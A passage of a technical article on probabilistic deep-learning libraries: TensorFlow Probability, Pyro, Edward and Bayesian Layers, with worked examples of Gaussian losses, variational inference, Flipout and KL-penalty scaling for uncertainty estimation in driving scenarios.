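Gradients are easy to calculate when the error comes from `log_prob`, because `log_prob` is a formula. They are less obvious for a random draw. If `sample` returned 24 metres, calculating the gradient with respect to the mean requires knowing what it would have returned had the mean been slightly larger.

To sample from a normal distribution, the library draws $x$ from a standard normal, which has no adjustable parameters, and computes $y = \text{scale} \times x + \text{loc}$, where `loc` is the mean and `scale` the standard deviation. With $x$ held fixed, increasing the mean raises $y$ by the same amount, and increasing the standard deviation changes $y$ by $x$ times the increase. This method, called reparameterization, lets gradients pass through the sample to the network's weights.

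Suppose the target is 25 metres and the loss is the average of $(y-25)^2$ over samples from the distribution with mean 23 and standard deviation 2. A draw of $x = 0.5$ gives $y = 24$. The estimated gradient is $2(24-25) = -2$ for the mean and $2(24-25)\times 0.5 = -1$ for the standard deviation. The exact values are −4 and +4, so the second estimate has the wrong sign. Averaging over many draws gives the right values, but single estimates vary from draw to draw, so methods that train on samples tend to be noisier than methods that train on a formula.

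Some distributions don't allow this. The usual sampler for the gamma distribution proposes a value and then accepts or rejects it, so a tiny change in the parameters can turn an acceptance into a rejection and make the sample jump. The 2017 library labelled each distribution as "fully reparameterized" or "not reparameterized" so that programmers could tell which kind they were using.

### The same design in PyTorch

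Dillon and colleagues wrote that PyTorch's developers were using their distributions and bijectors as the basis for similar features, and that the Pyro and ZhuSuan probabilistic programming systems were doing the same. The resulting PyTorch module, `torch.distributions`, is close enough that anyone who has learned one library can read code for the other:

| Task | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
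| Compute a log-probability | `log_prob` | `log_prob` |
| Draw a sample | `sample` | `sample`, or `rsample` if gradients must pass through it |
| Describe the dimensions | Batch shape, event shape | Batch shape, event shape |
| Package an invertible function | `Bijector` | `Transform` |
| Apply it to a distribution | `TransformedDistribution` | `TransformedDistribution` |

The main practical difference from PyTorch is in sampling. In PyTorch, a programmer who wants gradients through the samples has to call `rsample`, which raises an error if the distribution doesn't support it. TensorFlow has one sampling method, so the programmer has to check the distribution's label to see whether it supports gradients through the samples.

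### From a distributions library to a toolbox

TensorFlow Probability, as announced in 2018, had five layers:

| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 | TensorFlow's numerical operations |
| 1 | Distributions and bijectors |
| 2 | Tools for building models: neural-network layers with uncertain weights, distributions with trainable parameters, and the Edward2 language |
| 3 | Inference: Markov chain Monte Carlo (which explores plausible parameter values by a guided random walk), variational inference and related optimizers |
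| 4 | Ready-made statistical models, such as one for time series, still marked "coming soon" |

In 2017, Dillon and colleagues ruled out approximate inference as a goal for the distributions library, to keep its methods fast and exact. TensorFlow Probability puts approximate methods in a separate layer above the distributions. A developer who only wants a network to output a mean and a standard deviation can mostly ignore that layer.

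Dillon, Shwe and Tran gave five reasons to use the toolbox, one of which was to quantify the uncertainty in predictions. The others came from general statistics, such as modelling grouped data or reconstructing hidden causes from measurements. Their announcement included no tool for testing calibration, so developers would have needed to write their own test of whether the reported uncertainty matched the errors.

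### Making the last layer a distribution

*Regression with Probabilistic Layers in TensorFlow Probability* (Sountsov, Suter and colleagues, 2019) shows that a network needs little code to output a distribution. The examples use Keras, the interface TensorFlow users commonly use to build networks by stacking layers. The key layer, `DistributionLambda`, passes the previous layer's numbers to a short function that returns a distribution object.

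The first model predicts a number $y$ from a number $x$. An ordinary layer computes $t = wx + b$, a straight line with two adjustable weights. `DistributionLambda` then turns $t$ into a normal distribution with mean $t$ and a standard deviation of 1. The model's output is an object that can return its mean, its standard deviation or the log-probability of any value of $y$.

Keras passes the loss function the correct answer, `y`, and the output of the last layer. Here that output is a distribution, `p_y`, so the loss can be a single line of code, `-p_y.log_prob(y)`. This is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and the same line works for any distribution the last layer returns. With a categorical distribution, which gives a probability to each class, it becomes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With a normal distribution of fixed width, it becomes squared error (the usual loss for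 regression), up to a scaling factor and a constant.

Sountsov and colleagues described their approach as writing models rather than losses. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is a natural choice of loss because it is a proper scoring rule. Even their tutorial has exceptions to the one-line loss. A Gaussian process (a model that assumes only that the function is smooth) needed its own loss function, and layers with uncertain weights, such as `DenseVariational`, add a penalty to the NLL.

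In the first model, the programmer fixes the standard deviation of the output distribution at 1, so it does not depend on the data. Training finds the same line as ordinary least squares, and the uncertainty is the same for every input. Sountsov and colleagues' data were visibly more scattered at large $x$, which this model could not represent.

In the second model, the ordinary layer has two outputs, $t_1$ and $t_2$. The first is the mean, and the second sets the standard deviation:

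$$\sigma = 0.001 + \text{softplus}(0.05\,t_2), \qquad \text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z).$$

The softplus function turns any number into a positive one, which is necessary because a standard deviation must be positive. The 0.001 keeps $\sigma$ away from zero, where a perfect fit to a single point would have infinite density. Everything else, including the loss, stays the same. After training, the predicted spread widened with $x$, as the spread of the data did. The tutorial shows this in plots and reports no calibration test or score on new data, so it demonstrates that the code works but does not measure how accurate the uncertainty is.

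A program can still lose the uncertainty that a model has learned. In Dillon and colleagues' regression example from 2017, the model learns a full distribution, but in prediction mode the code returns only the mean. When other code needs plain numbers from a `DistributionLambda` layer, the layer draws a random sample by default, so two identical requests return different predictions. In September 2024, a user who had noticed this asked on Google's developer forum how anyone could be sure of the exact value. Code can avoid the random draw by explicitly requesting the distribution's mean and standard deviation. Otherwise, a car's planning stage might treat a random draw as the best estimate of a distance.

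### The Gaussian loss by hand

For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the complete loss for an observation $y$ is

$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma + \frac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi,$$

where the last term is always 0.92. Suppose the network puts the wall at 23 metres and it is really at 25, an error of 2. With $\sigma = 1$, the loss is 2 + 0 + 0.92 = 2.92. With $\sigma = 2$, it is 0.5 + 0.69 + 0.92 = 2.11, which is the log-probability of −2.11 from earlier with its sign reversed. Reporting more uncertainty reduced the loss, although the estimate of the distance was no better. The table shows what happens at other widths, and when the estimate is exactly right:

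| Standard deviation | Loss if the error is 0 | Loss if the error is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 8.23 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.92 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.11 |
| 4 | 2.31 | 2.43 |

The best standard deviation for a known error follows from setting the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma} = \frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\sigma^3} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma = |y - \mu|.$$

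The network's error on a new input is unknown, so the network has to give similar inputs similar standard deviations. The average loss is lowest when these match the inputs' typical error. If half of a group of similar images have an error of 0 and the other half an error of 2, the average squared error is 2. The best $\sigma$ is its square root, 1.41, which gives an average loss of 1.77, compared with 1.92 for $\sigma = 1$ and 1.86 for $\sigma = 2$.

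### How learned noise can hide errors

The same loss also trains the mean, and its gradient there is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

Dividing by the variance makes sense when some data really are noisier than others. If two measurements of the same distance have standard deviations of 1 metre and 10 metres, their plain average has a standard deviation of 5.0 metres, much worse than the first measurement alone. Weighting each measurement by one over its variance reduces this to just under 1.0 metre.

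But the loss measures only the size of the error, not whether it comes from noise in the data or from the network not having learned that point yet. Early in training, a network usually fits some inputs worse than others. It can lower the loss on those inputs quickly by raising $\sigma$, but a larger $\sigma$ weakens the gradient that would improve the mean. Once $\sigma$ matches the typical error, the gradient on the mean is about one divided by that error, so it is smallest where the predictions are worst.

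Suppose the errors are about 0.1 on easy inputs and 10 on hard ones, and $\sigma$ has adjusted to match the error size in each case. The gradient on the mean is then about 10 for the easy inputs and 0.1 for the hard ones. With a fixed standard deviation of 1, it would be about 0.1 for the easy inputs and 10 for the hard ones.

The loss is still lower when the network learns the hard inputs. It is 3.72 at an error of 10 with $\sigma = 10$, and −0.88 at an error of 0.1 with $\sigma = 0.1$ (a density can exceed 1, so the loss can be negative). But training follows the local slope of the loss, which is almost flat at the bad solution.

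Seitzer and co-authors analysed this failure in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022); "heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies with the input. In one of their demonstrations, a network with learned noise failed to fit even a simple sine curve. They proposed multiplying each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the mean becomes

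$$\frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2 - 2\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the original loss unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as squared error would. They suggested $\beta = 0.5$ as a compromise:

| Typical error, with $\sigma$ matching it | Gradient size, $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

A simpler remedy is to train the mean with a fixed standard deviation first, then let the network learn the noise. This amounts to running the tutorial's two models in order. It avoids the trap early on but loses the benefit of weighting when the noise varies. With any of these methods, a developer still has to find out whether the remaining errors come from noise. It would help to measure the same scene repeatedly and to check whether a larger network or longer training reduces the errors.

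A calibration test alone would probably miss the problem. If a network's distance estimates for cyclists at dusk are wrong by about 10 metres and the network outputs a standard deviation of 10 metres, its uncertainty is well calibrated. A car using it might slow down for every cyclist at dusk, or engineers might conclude that dusk is inherently too noisy for the camera and stop trying to improve the network.

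The learned noise can also be too small. A large network may fit its training examples almost perfectly, so $\sigma$ shrinks to match those tiny errors. If the network learns $\sigma = 0.1$ and then makes an error of 1 on a new input, the loss is 48.6, compared with 1.42 for $\sigma = 1$. Such overconfidence is the regression version of what Guo and colleagues found in classifiers, and one can detect it by scoring the model on data it did not train on.

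### What the output leaves out

Training on the NLL makes the predicted spread match errors on the training data. Where there are no training data, the spread is whatever the fitted formula gives, which can be far too small. In the tutorial's second model, the standard deviation rises with $x$, so it can be smallest at values of $x$ below the training data. Suppose the training data lie between 0 and 3 and the fitted model has $0.05\,t_2 = x$. The standard deviation is then 3.05 at $x = 3$ and 0.69 at $x = 0$, but only 0.05 at $x = -3$, outside the data. At $x = -10$ it is close to its floor of 0.001, and an error of 1 would be nearly a thousand standard deviations.

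A more flexible network might not extrapolate in this direction, but the loss still would not make it less certain far from the data. The predicted standard deviation estimates aleatoric uncertainty, so it can be small on an unfamiliar scene even when the prediction is wrong. In later examples, Sountsov and colleagues addressed this by making the weights uncertain too. The model with both uncertain weights and learned noise predicted more spread on both sides of the data, which the model with only learned noise could not do.

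The output is also limited by the type of distribution the programmer chooses. Suppose a pedestrian will either stay at the kerb or step 3 metres into the road, with equal probability. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, so its most likely position is one the pedestrian will never occupy. A mixture of two narrow normal distributions would describe both outcomes, and the library has had a class for mixtures since 2017. But the programmer has to foresee that there are two possible outcomes, much as someone at Uber would have had to foresee that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks.

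### The library since 2019

TensorFlow Probability now runs on JAX, a newer Google library for numerical computing, as well as on TensorFlow. According to TensorFlow's tutorial, a programmer only has to import the JAX version, which the project calls a "substrate", to use the library as before.

TensorFlow's built-in Keras has been Keras 3 since version 2.16, but TensorFlow Probability 0.25 is not compatible with Keras 3, according to its release notes. To use the library's neural-network layers, TensorFlow users have to install the older Keras 2 separately as `tf_keras`. The 2019 tutorial's code also needs changes before it will run on a current installation.

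New versions have also become rare. piwheels' *tensorflow-probability*, a list of the package's releases, shows four new numbered versions in 2022 (0.16 to 0.19), four in 2023 and two in 2024. The last of these, 0.25, came out on November 8, 2024, and the only change in its release notes added a mean and variance to the categorical distribution. The developers tested it on TensorFlow 2.18, but TensorFlow had reached version 2.20 by August 2025 (TensorFlow, 2025).

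The project still showed some activity in the spring of 2026. Its code repository was open and had received new code in late April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, which also counted 710 unresolved issues. *tensorflow_probability*, an entry in the package directory DepScope, lists version 0.25 and about 257,000 downloads a week. DepScope's *tfp_nightly* lists a test build of version 0.26 from May 3, 2026, but projects usually produce such builds automatically, so it is weak evidence of how much development continued. Google's forum lists 19 discussions of the library dated 2024 and nine dated 2025. A developer starting a safety-critical system on the library's TensorFlow version would have to plan for the possibility that this version never becomes compatible with newer software.

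TensorFlow Probability's design may outlast its code. ONNX is an open format for moving trained neural networks between frameworks and hardware. An exported network can carry the two numbers $t_1$ and $t_2$, but the receiving software must also be set up to treat them as a normal distribution and to convert $t_2$ into a standard deviation. In December 2025, Parbhu, Andreas Fehlner and Adam Pocock proposed support for probabilistic models to ONNX's steering committee (Parbhu, 2025, *ONNX Support for Stan*). A working group existed by March 2026. Its announcement, *ONNX Probabilistic Programming Working Group*, credits TensorFlow Probability with pioneering many of the field's abstractions, including its distributions and bijectors. The group wants to add both to the format and to support PyMC, Stan, Pyro and other systems.

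The work was at an early stage. In *Call for Contributors*, a discussion on the Julia programming language forum, an organiser wrote that the group was still consolidating its specification for random numbers. Random numbers need a common specification because a model that draws samples should give reproducible results when it runs in parallel or on several machines.

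## Edward, Pyro and Bayesian Layers: distributions over a network's weights

A network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation still has only one set of weights, so its output can't show whether other weights fit the training data just as well. Suppose lines through the origin with slopes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 all fit some measurements near $x = 0$. Their predictions differ by at most 0.2 at $x = 1$, but by up to 4 at $x = 20$. Ordinary training returns only one line, so it doesn't show how much the predictions vary. Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore requires many plausible networks.

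Researchers at universities, Uber and Google released Edward, Pyro and Bayesian Layers between 2016 and 2019. These tools let a programmer give each weight in a network a distribution instead of a single value. A program can then sample many networks and compare their predictions.

### Averaging over plausible networks

Bayes' rule defines which weights are plausible after training on data $D$:

$$P(w \mid D) = \frac{P(w)\,P(D \mid w)}{P(D)}$$

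The prior, $P(w)$, is the distribution of the weights before any data. The likelihood, $P(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. The result, $P(w \mid D)$, is the posterior. To predict the label $\hat{y}$ of a new input $\hat{x}$, one averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}, D) = \int P(\hat{y} \mid \hat{x}, w)\,P(w \mid D)\,dw$$

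Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compare this to an ensemble of uncountably many networks. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of practical size, because the denominator $P(D)$ is an integral over every setting of the weights. Even with only 100 weights, a grid with ten values for each has $10^{100}$ points.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with $q(w)$, the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Usually $q$ gives every weight its own independent normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Finding the best $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is an optimisation problem, which deep-learning frameworks handle well.

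### The evidence lower bound

"Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between two log-densities:

$$\text{KL}[q \,\|\, p] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log q(w) - \log p(w)\bigr]$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The posterior is unknown, but one can substitute Bayes' rule for it:

$$\text{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, P(w \mid D)] = \underbrace{\text{KL}[q(w) \,\|\, P(w)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(D \mid w)]}_{\text{cost } F} + \log P(D)$$

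The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so minimising $F$ also minimises the divergence from the posterior. Because the divergence can't be negative, $-F$ can never exceed $\log P(D)$. Statisticians call $P(D)$ the evidence, and $-F$ the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

The second term of $F$ is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) from ordinary training, averaged over networks drawn from $q$. The first is a penalty for moving away from the prior. If the prior for a weight is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its penalty is

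$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1) - \ln \sigma.$$

*Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the $\mu^2$ term works like weight decay. The $-\ln \sigma$ term grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, which keeps the weight's distribution from collapsing to a single value.

A network with one weight is small enough to check by hand. It predicts $y = wx$ with noise of standard deviation 1, has the prior above, and is trained on one example, $x = 1$ and $y = 2$. The exact posterior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and $\log P(D)$ is −2.27. If $q$ starts out equal to the prior, the penalty is zero and the average NLL is 3.42, so the bound is −3.42. The gap of 1.15 between the bound and $\log P(D)$ equals the divergence between $q$ and the posterior. Training can close this gap because the posterior is normal. In a deep network, $\log P(D)$ is unknown,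 so a developer can see the bound rise but not know how far $q$ still is from the posterior.

### Training with random weights

In Bayes by Backprop, Blundell and colleagues got gradients by reparameterizing each weight as $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Ordinary training code then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$. Adding small terms to that gradient gives the gradient for $\mu$, and multiplying the gradient for $w$ by $\epsilon$ gives most of the gradient for $\sigma$. The method doubles the number of parameters, because each weight needs a mean and a standard deviation.

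A gradient from one random draw of the weights is noisy. Averaging over a batch of examples reduces this noise only if each example has its own draw. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, separate draws for a batch of 128 examples would need 128 million random numbers. Programs therefore usually drew the weights once per batch, so all the examples shared a random error that averaging couldn't remove.

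Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a cheaper way to vary the draws. Each random weight is its mean plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent and symmetric around zero, flipping the sign of any of them leaves its distribution unchanged. Flipout draws one matrix of deviations, $\Delta W$, for the whole batch and then flips its signs differently for each example $n$:

$$\Delta W_n = \Delta W \circ r_n s_n^{\top}$$

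Here $r_n$ and $s_n$ are random lists of +1s and −1s, and $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. With $r = (1, -1)$ and $s = (-1, 1)$, for example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} -0.3 & -0.1 \\ 0.2 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The large layer now needs only 2,000 random signs per example instead of a million new deviations.

Wen and colleagues also worked out the effect on the variance of the gradient. For a batch of $N$ examples it is

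$$\frac{\alpha}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}(\beta + \gamma)$$

when all examples share a draw. Fully independent draws leave only the first term, and Flipout removes $\beta$ but not $\gamma$. With invented values of $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.001$, a batch of 1,000 has a variance of 1.10 with a shared draw, 0.101 with Flipout and 0.100 with independent draws. In the networks that Wen and colleagues measured, $\gamma$ was so small that Flipout did about as well as independent draws at every batch size. It needs two matrix multiplications where a shared draw needs one, so a training step takes roughly twice as long. Flipout only makes the search for the best $q$ less noisy. If independent normal distributions describe the posterior badly, they still will.

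### Edward

Edward, by Dustin Tran, David Blei and others, came out in 2016 and added random variables to TensorFlow. A random variable in Edward has a distribution, and a program can add or multiply it like an ordinary array.

In their 2018 announcement of TensorFlow Probability, Dillon and colleagues used Edward2, the successor to Edward, to model ratings of university courses. The program draws an effect for each student, since some give higher marks than others, and one for each instructor. It adds these effects to a few fixed terms and draws the rating from a normal distribution whose mean is the sum. Running the program produces simulated ratings, while inference starts from real ratings and estimates the effects that probably produced them. The accompanying tutorial did this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of the guided random walk in the library's inference layer.

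This suits a statistical model with a few named quantities better than a network with millions of weights. Programmers building a Bayesian neural network in the original Edward had to write out the network's arithmetic and manage its variables themselves. Edward also used TensorFlow's static graphs, which fix the computation before it runs, so the outcome of one random draw couldn't determine how many more draws a program made.

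### Pyro, and one training step in detail

In November 2017, Uber released Pyro, which is built on PyTorch. PyTorch constructs its graph as the program runs, so a Pyro program could, for example, draw the number of people hidden behind a parked van and then draw a position for each of them. *Pyro* (Bingham, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a language with only two additions to Python: `pyro.sample`, which marks a random draw, and `pyro.param`, which registers a number for training to adjust. PyTorch had no high-performance library of distributions at the time, so several of Pyro's developers helped write one.

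For variational inference, a programmer writes two functions. The model describes how weights and data arise. The guide is Pyro's name for $q$, and it must contain a matching draw for every unobserved draw in the model. For the network with one weight, leaving out the import lines, they could look like this:

```
def model(x):
    w = pyro.sample("w", Normal(0., 1.))
    return pyro.sample("y", Normal(w * x, 1.))

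def conditioned(x, y):
    return pyro.condition(model, data={"y": y})(x)

def guide(x, y):
    mu = pyro.param("mu", torch.tensor(0.))
    sigma = pyro.param("sigma", torch.tensor(1.),
                       constraint=positive)
    pyro.sample("w", Normal(mu, sigma))

svi = SVI(conditioned, guide, SGD({"lr": 0.1}), Trace_ELBO())
svi.step(torch.tensor(1.), torch.tensor(2.))
```

The same `pyro.sample` line has to do different things at different times. As Uber explained when it released Pyro, a draw in the guide should produce a new value, while the matching draw in the model should reuse that value. Pyro manages this with effect handlers, small wrappers that change what a `sample` line does without changing the function around it. The last line of the program uses three of them:

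1. Trace runs the guide and records its draws. Suppose it draws $w = 0.5$, which has a log-density of −1.04 under the guide.
2. Condition sets $y$ to the observed value, 2. Replay then runs the model with the recorded $w = 0.5$ in place of a new draw. The log-density of $w$ under the prior is also −1.04, and that of $y$ is −2.04.
3. Pyro adds the model's two log-densities and subtracts the guide's, which gives −2.04 as an estimate of the lower bound.
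4. PyTorch computes the gradient of the loss (the estimate with its sign reversed). For `mu` it is −1.5 from the data and +0.5 from the prior, or −1.0 in total. With a learning rate of 0.1, `mu` moves from 0 to 0.1, towards the correct value of 1.

This one step also raises `sigma` from 1 to about 1.16, although the best value is 0.71. The estimate of −2.04 is above $\log P(D)$, which can happen because only the average over many draws, −3.42, is a lower bound. Training works because such errors average out over many steps.

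Effect handlers let a researcher write a new inference algorithm without changing the model, but their bookkeeping takes time. Bingham and colleagues trained an image-generating network in Pyro and in plain PyTorch. Pyro raised the time per update from 3.8 to 6.8 milliseconds with small layers and from 7.7 to 10.1 milliseconds with larger ones, so the overhead matters less for big networks.

*Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2018) compares how Edward and Pyro estimate a coin's bias. A Pyro programmer attaches the data to the model before running inference, whereas an Edward programmer passes the data to the inference step. According to the paper, both languages also add abstractions to a framework that already has several, which can complicate the code.

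### Bayesian Layers

Pyro can turn an ordinary network into a Bayesian one by intercepting each weight as the network creates it and replacing it with a random draw. Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues argued in *Bayesian Layers* (2019) that this works for Bayes by Backprop but rules out less noisy methods such as Flipout, which need to change the layer's arithmetic as well as its weights.

Bayesian Layers puts the uncertainty inside the layer. A programmer replaces `tf.keras.layers.Conv2D`, a standard image-processing layer, with `ed.layers.Conv2DFlipout` and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The new layer takes the same inputs and has the same settings, but two of the settings change meaning. The initialiser, which normally sets a weight's starting value, supplies $q$, the approximate distribution over the weights. The regulariser, which normally penalises large weights, supplies the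 KL penalty.

This convenience ties the model to one method of inference. Markov chain Monte Carlo, for example, has to handle all the weights together, so it fits poorly into separate layers. Tran and colleagues suggested that researchers who want to keep the model separate from the inference use the layers inside Edward2 programs.

Their largest test was an English-French translation network with 2.8 billion parameters. Making most of its layers Bayesian increased the parameter count to over 5 billion and the training time from 13 hours to 16, on 512 of Google's specialised processors. The BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, went from 43.9 to 43.8. Calibration error, using a measure designed for whole sentences, fell from 90.3% to 20.8%.

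That is a large improvement for three more hours of training. But Tran and colleagues compared the Bayesian network only with the ordinary one, not with an ensemble or a simple correction of the confidences after training. They called the network well-calibrated, which seems generous for an error of 20.8%. In a second test, a Bayesian version of an agent that controls a simulated running cheetah matched the original's score. The two tests show that the software can handle large models, but they are weak evidence that the uncertainty is reliable.

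### The tutorial's third and fourth models

TensorFlow Probability has similar layers. Sountsov and colleagues used one of them, `DenseVariational`, for the last two straight-line models in their 2019 tutorial. The third model has a fixed noise of 1, like the first, but its slope and intercept are random. Each call to the model draws a new line, so the tutorial calls it 100 times and plots the lines. The fourth model also outputs the noise, as the second does, so each draw gives both a line and a noise width that varies with $x$.

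The tutorial also trains the location of the prior, because choosing one by hand is hard without knowledge of the problem. Sountsov and colleagues acknowledged that this gives up some of the prior's protection against overfitting. Blundell and colleagues had tried training the prior in larger networks and got worse results. A prior has few parameters, so it quickly adapts to the network's poor starting weights and then keeps the weights near them. This is probably harmless in the tutorial's model, which has only a slope and an intercept, but it may be a problem for someone who copies the code into a deep network.

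### How much the KL penalty should count

The derivation adds the penalty once for the whole training set, but training works through small batches. If a program splits the data into $M$ batches and adds up the NLL in each, every batch should get $1/M$ of the penalty. (Blundell and colleagues preferred to put more of it on the early batches. With three batches, their shares would be 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.) Keras averages the NLL over the batch instead of adding it up, so for a training set of $n$ examples the loss should be

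$$\text{average NLL} + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{KL}.$$

Several published examples fail to scale the penalty. The code in the 2018 announcement adds the whole penalty to the NLL of every image. It trains on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so the penalty counts 50,000 times in each pass through the data instead of once. The March 2019 tutorial also leaves the penalty unscaled. Its code doesn't use `DenseVariational`'s `kl_weight` setting, which R Documentation's *layer_dense_variational* describes as the amount by which to scale the KL loss.

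Other code from 2019 correctly divided the penalty by the size of the dataset, including that of Tran and colleagues and RStudio's *Variational convnets with tfprobability* (2019), a guide for R users. The current version of the tutorial's notebook on TensorFlow's website sets `kl_weight` to one over the number of data points. This correction was made by May 2020, when Campbell quoted the corrected line in *Weights and biases in probabilistic regression example* (2020), a question to Google's forum about the notebook's output. But the example in TensorFlow's *tfp.layers.DenseFlipout*, the reference page for another layer, leaves the penalty unscaled, even though the page tells readers to scale it.

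For the tutorial's third model, one can work out the effect exactly. If the penalty counts $c$ times per pass, the loss is lowest at

$$\sigma_{\text{slope}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{c + \sum x_i^2}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{intercept}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{c + n}}.$$

The notebook draws 150 values of $x$ evenly from −20 to 60, so $\sum x_i^2$ is about 140,000. The table compares the resulting uncertainties with those in the notebook's printed output:

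| | Slope | Intercept | Height of the line at $x = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty counts once | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Penalty counts 150 times | 0.033 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current notebook, as printed | 0.028 | 0.17 | 1.7 |

Sountsov and colleagues remarked that their plot showed "quite a bit of uncertainty about the linear relationship". If they used the same 150 points, most of that uncertainty probably came from the missing scale. The error also removes the defining property of epistemic uncertainty, which is that it shrinks with more data. When the penalty counts $n$ times, the uncertainty in the intercept is 0.71 whether there are 150 points or 150 million. With a fixed prior, the error also distorts the estimates. A model that predicts a single constant would end up halfway between the prior's mean and the average of the data, however much data it had.

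The last row is more surprising, because the current notebook has the right scale. The uncertainty in its slope is about ten times what it would be at the minimum of the loss, so the optimiser evidently hadn't reached the minimum. The widths of the weight distributions may need much longer training than their means. A student's question on the same forum, *is it normal that denseflipout produce a different uncertainty estimation* (P., 2022), mentions a Bayesian network that needed about 40,000 passes through the data, even though its NLL had already dropped by pass 6,000.

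Even the first row is an approximation, since it treats the slope and intercept as independent. In the exact posterior they are correlated, because a steeper line must have a lower intercept to pass through the same data. At $x = -20$ the exact uncertainty is about 0.16, and the approximation gives 0.10.

Omitting the penalty entirely makes the uncertainty collapse, because nothing then stops $\sigma$ from shrinking to zero. This may have happened in published research. In the thread that P. started, Josh Dillon of the TensorFlow Probability team asked another participant, Matias Valdenegro, whether one of his papers had left out the KL term. That would explain why the paper reported zero epistemic uncertainty for Flipout on its selected examples. Valdenegro didn't reply in the thread.

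P. had trained one network with Flipout and one with a form of dropout (which switches off random parts of a network) on the same thousand points, and the Flipout network gave a much larger spread. Valdenegro replied that different approximations give different results and that no uncertainty is the true one. P. then asked how to tell which was better. A good way to judge the complete predictive distributions is to compare the two networks' NLL on data that neither has seen. No such test exists for the epistemic part alone, because the data contain no correct value for it.

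### Splitting the total

Once a program can draw several networks, it can compute the entropy split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose two networks drawn from $q$ classify a shape at the roadside as a pedestrian or a post. The table uses natural logarithms:

| The two networks' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

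The totals are equal, but a car might treat the object as unfamiliar in the top row and wait for a clearer view in the bottom row.

These numbers depend on $q$ as well as on the data. If a programmer forgets the KL penalty and $q$ collapses onto the first network, every draw gives 90/10. The total then falls to 0.325 and the epistemic part to zero, although the car has no new data about the object.

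For a regression model, the corresponding split is between the average noise variance and the variance of the predicted means. This split can be checked for the notebook's fourth model because the code that generated the data is known. At $x = 60$, the printed weights imply a noise variance of about 3.6 and a variance between lines of about 10.6, so three quarters of the model's uncertainty counts as epistemic. But the noise that the code added at that point has a variance of 14.1. The model's total variance happens to be close to this figure, but its noise estimate is about a quarter of the true value.

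The data also contain a wave, up to 7.5 high near $x = 60$, that no straight line can follow. A straight-line model would have to count the wave as noise however much data it had, but the tutorial's more flexible Gaussian process found it in the same data. This is the problem of model-dependent noise that *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* raised. It also illustrates the objection from Bickford Smith and colleagues, since disagreement among straight lines is a poor estimate of how much unlimited data and a better model could improve the predictions.

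Kendall and Gal's measure of epistemic uncertainty rose on unfamiliar scenes, which supports separating it from other uncertainty. A developer might therefore reasonably use disagreement among predictions as a warning sign after testing it on such inputs. But the high correlations that Mucsányi and colleagues found suggest that this disagreement will often add little information beyond the total uncertainty.

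### What became of the software

Edward2 was part of TensorFlow Probability in 2018. By the end of 2019 it had its own code repository at Google, which also contained Bayesian Layers.

Pyro left Uber's control in early 2019, when it joined the Linux Foundation's Deep Learning Foundation, a neutral host for open-source projects. In an interview that Uber (2019) published, project leaders Fritz Obermeyer and Noah Goodman named MIT, Harvard, Stanford, Northeastern and the Broad Institute as users. Obermeyer said usage was hard to track because many papers relied on Pyro without citing it. He also said Uber used Pyro to combine sensor data when building maps for its self-driving vehicles, to forecast time series and to allocate advertising budgets. These uses differ from the task that failed in Tempe, which was recognising an object in the road and predicting its path.

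NumPyro brought Pyro's way of writing models to JAX, and Pyro itself was still among the ONNX working group's target systems in March 2026.

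## The 2019 Google test of uncertainty estimates on changed data

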